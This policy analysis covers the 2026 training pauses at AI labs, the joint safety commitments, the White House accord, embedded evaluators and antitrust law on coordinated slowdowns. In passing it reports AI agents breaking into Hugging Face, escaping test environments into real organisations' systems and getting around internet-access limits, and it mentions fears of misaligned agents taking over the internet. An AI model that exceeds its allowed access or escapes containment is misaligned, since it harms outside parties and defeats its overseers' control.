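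Kaplan's argument fits the racing model, in which one team's caution has little effect when many teams are competing. But Anthropic already had rivals in 2023. By 2026, the likelihood that the company would have to keep its promise had changed.

OpenAI had adopted a similar exception in April 2025. Its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities, lets it relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and conclude that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them. Because both companies' caution depends on what rivals do, the least careful lab can lower the standard for the others.

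In June 2026, Anthropic said it would support a pause if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" stopped under the same conditions, Fortune (2026) reported. The company cited treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said he didn't think the statement was a genuine call to slow down, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The same week, OpenAI argued that no single lab should decide the pace of AI and that democratic governments should make the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

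### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI was the first lab to stop a major part of its training that summer. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Axios reported in August that the pause had lasted two weeks. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In September, after an agent in a training run got around limits on its internet access, the company said it would pause other training and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards.

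Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks in August. It had its own reason to do so, apart from OpenAI's pause. In July it had disclosed that Claude models had broken out of test environments and into the systems of real organisations. Each company seems to have stopped because of what its own models had done.

On 30 November, Amodei announced another delay, which didn't follow an incident. Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model, the first and most expensive stage of building it, from November to January. According to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he said the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard of safety and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January.

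Six weeks is a short delay, but US labs are rarely more than a few months apart. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If so, Anthropic could make about as much progress in six weeks in late 2026 as in twelve weeks at the earlier speed. The delay set Anthropic back less than that, because smaller research projects continued.

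Outsiders have good reasons to doubt how much the announcement tells them. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date and that the company alone decides when it's ready. Anthropic had already told investors in its October prospectus that it was delaying a pretraining run by more than a month. False statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, so the delay was probably real, but it wasn't a new concession in November. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November.

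Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors didn't seem worried. But Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay.

OpenAI's leaders responded within hours but didn't match the delay. Altman and Greg Brockman instead proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI system could become, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). There is no sign that any other lab had, by early December, postponed a training run because of Anthropic's decision. Three days is not much time, though, and rivals had known since October that Anthropic was delaying something.

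### Joint commitments before 2026

AI companies should find a promise easier to keep when their competitors make it too, because no company has to fall behind alone. They have made several such joint promises, mostly at the request of governments.

| Agreement | Companies | Main terms | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (July 2023) | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI; 16 companies by July 2024 | Test models before release, protect them from theft, label AI-generated content | None |
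| Frontier Model Forum (July 2023) | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI; Amazon and Meta joined in 2024 | Fund safety research and share information about threats | None by government |
| Seoul commitments (May 2024) | 16 companies at first and 20 later, including xAI and China's Zhipu AI | Publish a safety framework; don't develop or deploy a model whose risks exceed the company's own limits | None |
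| EU code of practice (July 2025) | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and others; xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused | Assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents, document models, respect copyright | Fines under the AI Act from August 2026 |

Companies have kept the White House commitments unevenly. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues used a rubric based on the eight commitments to score all 16 signatories on what they had disclosed publicly. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was 53%. On protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

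A company that scored zero may still have had adequate security, and may have had good reasons not to describe its defences in public. But the commitments were meant to reassure outsiders, who can judge the companies only by the public record.

The Seoul commitments came closest to a joint promise to stop. Each company agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risks below set thresholds. But each company chose its own thresholds, so two companies could keep the same promise while accepting very different risks.

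Twelve of the 20 signatories had published safety frameworks by the end of 2025. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded the frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where accidents can kill people. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 documents would have scored 52%. Almost none of the frameworks specified what capabilities would make the company pause development, so it would be hard to show that a company had broken its promise to stop.

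Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, argued in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024) against judging such frameworks by the standards of mature industries. He saw them as first attempts that companies would improve with experience, and thought critics should look at how often companies revised them. This is reasonable for a new practice, but Anthropic's revision in February 2026 removed its clearest limit on itself, so frequent revisions aren't necessarily improvements.

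The EU code has more force than the other agreements because signing it gives a company a simpler way to show that it follows a binding law, the AI Act. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. The act still applies to Meta, so it has to show compliance some other way, and the Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The code doesn't require labs to develop models more slowly.

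The members of the Frontier Model Forum, which doesn't include xAI, signed an agreement in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities. Much of what they share is confidential, so outsiders can't easily assess whether they comply.

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models that summer and published their findings. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* reported that Anthropic found two of OpenAI's reasoning models were aligned (that is, behaved as intended) at least as well as its own, but saw "concerning behavior" in two older models. The companies had agreed only to test models, so neither had to trust the other to slow development.

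### The September proposals

The debate turned to slowing development in September 2026. Employees of AI companies had signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, and Amodei linked to it when he published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) on 12 September. He said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He thought a similar group could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

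Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each lab would give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's to check whether the lab followed its own safety practices. Anthropic committed to this step immediately. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

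Embedding evaluators in AI companies makes an agreement to slow down more credible, because a company has little reason to slow down if it can't tell whether its rivals are doing the same. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that companies could limit computing power, training runs or the use of AI to improve AI. An embedded evaluator could observe all three, while rivals mostly see the finished products.

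Altman said within hours that he agreed and that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access. Because he was responding so quickly to a specific proposal, this is unusually good evidence that one lab changed a rival's conduct, or at least its stated plans. But OpenAI might have accepted some kind of embedded evaluator anyway, since it had just endorsed California's bills on independent assessment and badly needed outside credibility after the Hugging Face attack.

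Amodei calls his explanation of how one lab influences others a "race to the top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices made them choose it, and says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi worries that candidates may praise whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. A rival that keeps losing recruits may still copy the practice, even if it misunderstands why recruits chose Anthropic.

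Other executives supported the plan but may not have agreed to the same thing. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed it. Elon Musk did too, but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding back finished models would reduce misuse by customers but would not prevent agents from escaping during a company's own tests, as OpenAI's did.

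Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed that the labs needed to act together. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, he argued that each already had a strong incentive to fix its models because nobody buys a dangerous product. That incentive works best when the buyer is the person who gets hurt. Hugging Face wasn't a customer when OpenAI's agents attacked it, so customer choice wouldn't have protected it, though a fear of lawsuits or bad publicity might have.

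In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted Amodei's point that commercial competition makes the risks worse but didn't think the industry should police itself. He also noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow.

The US and Chinese governments, whose support Amodei needed, were less receptive. Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's *Global Times* described the proposal as an attempt to preserve American dominance. So the labs' support had little immediate effect on either government's position on the speed of development.

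### The White House accord

The White House did take up the idea of outside evaluators. On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to:

- monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use
- have an internal team check that these controls work
- have an independent auditor or evaluator check them too
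- have an independent committee of the board oversee the results and make sure that problems get fixed.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, although the companies promised to meet regularly to set standards. It doesn't ask anyone to slow down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves".

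Anthropic probably deserves some credit for the outside evaluators, since Amodei had proposed a stronger version 17 days earlier. But Illinois had already required annual audits. Zuckerberg, who had opposed a coordinated slowdown, signed the accord and called it "a significant positive step". Meta had refused to sign the EU code, so its willingness to sign the accord suggests that the accord commits companies to much less. The accord leaves out the parts of Amodei's plan that would have limited development.

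The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the accord as saying that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. A legislator who wants mandatory audits could cite this line against a company that signed, but a company could also cite the accord as proof that a law isn't needed yet.

### What companies had carried out by December

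Both labs let in some outside evaluators that autumn, but neither seems to have given them the full access that it promised.

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. The two companies already ran a joint business group, but a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* says that Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years, whereas Tom's Guide says that Anthropic funds the evaluation directly and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety. In both accounts, Accenture receives money from Anthropic, which gives it a reason not to upset the company.

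Anthropic also let METR review internal data and interview staff. METR found that Anthropic's development had roughly doubled in speed, which must have been inconvenient for a company asking everyone to slow down. This finding is better evidence of METR's independence than a statement about its funding would be. The American Conservative complains that METR has received money from Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder that Karnofsky co-founded.

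OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, gives the details.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models might secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI can ask for confidential details to be redacted |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
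| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

These are serious assessments by credible organisations, and no law required them. But the evaluators have no access to OpenAI's internal chat, and OpenAI limits which staff they can talk to. None of the four is responsible for checking whether the company follows its own safety rules, which was the main purpose of embedded evaluators in Amodei's proposal. OpenAI presented the agreements as carrying out the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. The accord is much easier to satisfy than the pledge because it doesn't promise employee-like access.

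OpenAI had also fired three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reported that two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Either way, the firings may make the remaining staff more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

thezvi thinks that Anthropic hasn't delivered full employee-like access either, partly because a lab has trade secrets to protect. The access would also achieve less than it seems to promise. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to learn from a test how a model will behave outside the test. Embedded evaluators are better placed to find out whether a company did what it said it would do.

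Anthropic took several other steps alone. It moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It also began a trial of a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using that model to make its successors more capable. During the wait, researchers can study the model, and the company can still use it for safety and security work.

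Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier lab to wait 60 to 90 days. His own company, Anthropic, waits 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest period he proposes. This is consistent with his view that the labs have to slow down together, but it also shows how little a company may be willing to do before its rivals join in. Outsiders would also struggle to check the 14 days, because Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work.

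Amodei's second step had made the least progress. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said in September that the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. There is no sign that these talks had produced a joint limit on training by December.

### What antitrust law allows

A lab can legally slow down on its own. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, applies only to agreements between separate companies, so Anthropic didn't need anyone's permission to delay its model.

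Competitors can also lobby together under the Noerr–Pennington doctrine, which comes from two Supreme Court cases in the 1960s. In the first, railways campaigned for laws that would hurt trucking companies. The Court held that this didn't violate the Sherman Act, because people have a right to petition their government and any resulting restriction on trade would come from the government. The protection doesn't cover a sham, such as a series of baseless lawsuits meant to exhaust a competitor.

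Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could therefore jointly ask Congress to make every lab wait 90 days. Agreeing among themselves to wait would carry much more legal risk, because a court might call that an output restriction, meaning an agreement among competitors to produce less.

The antitrust risk depends largely on which of two tests the court uses. Under the *per se* rule, some agreements are illegal regardless of the companies' reasons. The law firm Holland & Knight includes among these "naked" output restrictions, whose only purpose is to limit production. Under the rule of reason, the court weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. The firm thinks a court would view labs that invest jointly in safety research but choose their own timelines very differently from labs that agree to slow down.

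A good safety argument might not protect an agreement among AI companies to slow development from antitrust law. In a 1978 case, a society of engineers had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition benefits the public, and companies can't decide otherwise for themselves.

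Lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington once refused to take new cases until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court held in 1990 that this boycott was illegal, even though the lawyers wanted a change in government policy, because they had imposed the restriction themselves. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had agreed to refuse the "all lawful uses" clause, the Pentagon could have made a similar complaint. The labs might have answered that they wanted limits on surveillance and weapons rather than more money, but they would have been taking a large legal risk that each could have avoided by refusing separately.

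Government encouragement doesn't remove the risk either. In 1940, oil companies argued that federal officials had known about their scheme to support petrol prices. The Court said this gave them no immunity, since only Congress could grant it. Trump's signature on the White House accord therefore doesn't protect the companies if their meetings on safety standards turn into an agreement on release dates.

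| What the labs do | Likely legal position |
|---|---|
| One lab delays a model without consulting others | Lawful |
| Several labs ask Congress to require a delay | Protected by Noerr–Pennington |
| Labs share technical information about security flaws | Usually lawful |
| Labs agree on common tests but set their own timelines | Probably judged by the rule of reason |
| Labs agree to delay training by the same number of weeks | High risk, possibly illegal *per se* |
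| Labs jointly refuse to sell until a buyer accepts their terms | High risk, possibly illegal *per se* |

Specialists disagree about how a court would treat a pacing agreement. David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the long run, Clubic reports. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge thinks the labs have hurt their case by talking about slowing down, when they could have offered to develop safety procedures together, with slower releases as a side effect.

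Working together on safety can also make products worse. European carmakers cooperated on exhaust-cleaning technology and then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion. Labs that agreed on a common safety standard could likewise treat it as a maximum.

### The proposed waiver and the charge of a cartel

Amodei asked the US government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". By early October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about an exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, described the exemption as broad. The companies' critics had reason to ask whether they wanted permission to talk about safety or to slow down together, since the two are very different.

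Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" when companies ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Lehane said OpenAI didn't need a waiver to discuss safety with its rivals. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, also thought existing law allowed legitimate cooperation on safety.

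They are probably right about sharing test results and security flaws, but that doesn't settle whether the labs could agree to limit training, the part of Amodei's plan that most needs legal protection.

The government could offer more certainty without a new law. Companies can ask the Justice Department to review a planned collaboration and say whether it intends to sue. Stanley Woodward, who heads the antitrust division, said any frontier lab with a concern would get a meeting, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. He also alluded to a 2014 statement in which the two antitrust agencies said properly designed sharing of information about cybersecurity threats was unlikely to raise antitrust problems. But that statement covered technical information and did not address the speed of development.

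The Biden administration withdrew the broader federal guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, and they have not been replaced. The Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on new guidelines in 2026. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) call the withdrawal "a costly error", and NetChoice, a technology trade group, wants the new guidelines to protect companies that set safety standards together. State attorneys general opposed automatic protection for information sharing, according to *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations*. Federal guidance doesn't stop states from suing, and customers and competitors can also sue for three times their losses, so only an act of Congress could reliably protect an agreement to slow down.

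David Sacks called the request for an exemption a pretext for building a cartel and described Anthropic and OpenAI as a duopoly. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to a small group of companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". The American Conservative argues that heavy regulation would strangle new companies and could hurt open-source competitors.

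The critics can quote Amodei, who wrote that coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If every lab pauses for six months, the leader is still ahead when work resumes. A challenger that is six months behind but moves one and a half times as fast would normally catch up in a year. A six-month pause for everyone would keep the leader ahead for 18 months instead of 12. If only the leader paused, the challenger would catch up in four months.

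The effect on competition depends heavily on which companies the pause covers. Amodei wants his rules to apply to companies at or near the frontier. A company well behind could keep improving and narrow the gap while the leaders waited, until it got close enough for the rules to apply. The leaders' closest rivals, such as Google or xAI, would have the most to lose, although the heads of AI at both companies supported Amodei's call.

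A subtler danger is that the leading labs would design the tests other companies have to pass. aicentral argues in *The “Safety” Cartel* that a company which helps set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model reaches the market. Shared investors add to this worry. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind and holds a stake in Anthropic, so it would lose less than an ordinary competitor if the two competed less. A government could reduce this danger by having people with no stake in any lab write the tests.

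Anthropic's six-week delay is hard to explain with the cartel theory, because a company that wanted only to restrain its rivals would have waited for them to agree before it delayed. But the delay was too short and too hard to verify to refute the theory.

In his November essay, Amodei asks Congress to impose the waiting period and to let regulators block the training of models that don't meet safety standards, so his proposal relies less on an agreement between companies. The labs could lobby together for such a law and wouldn't need an antitrust waiver to obey it, but Trump could still veto it.
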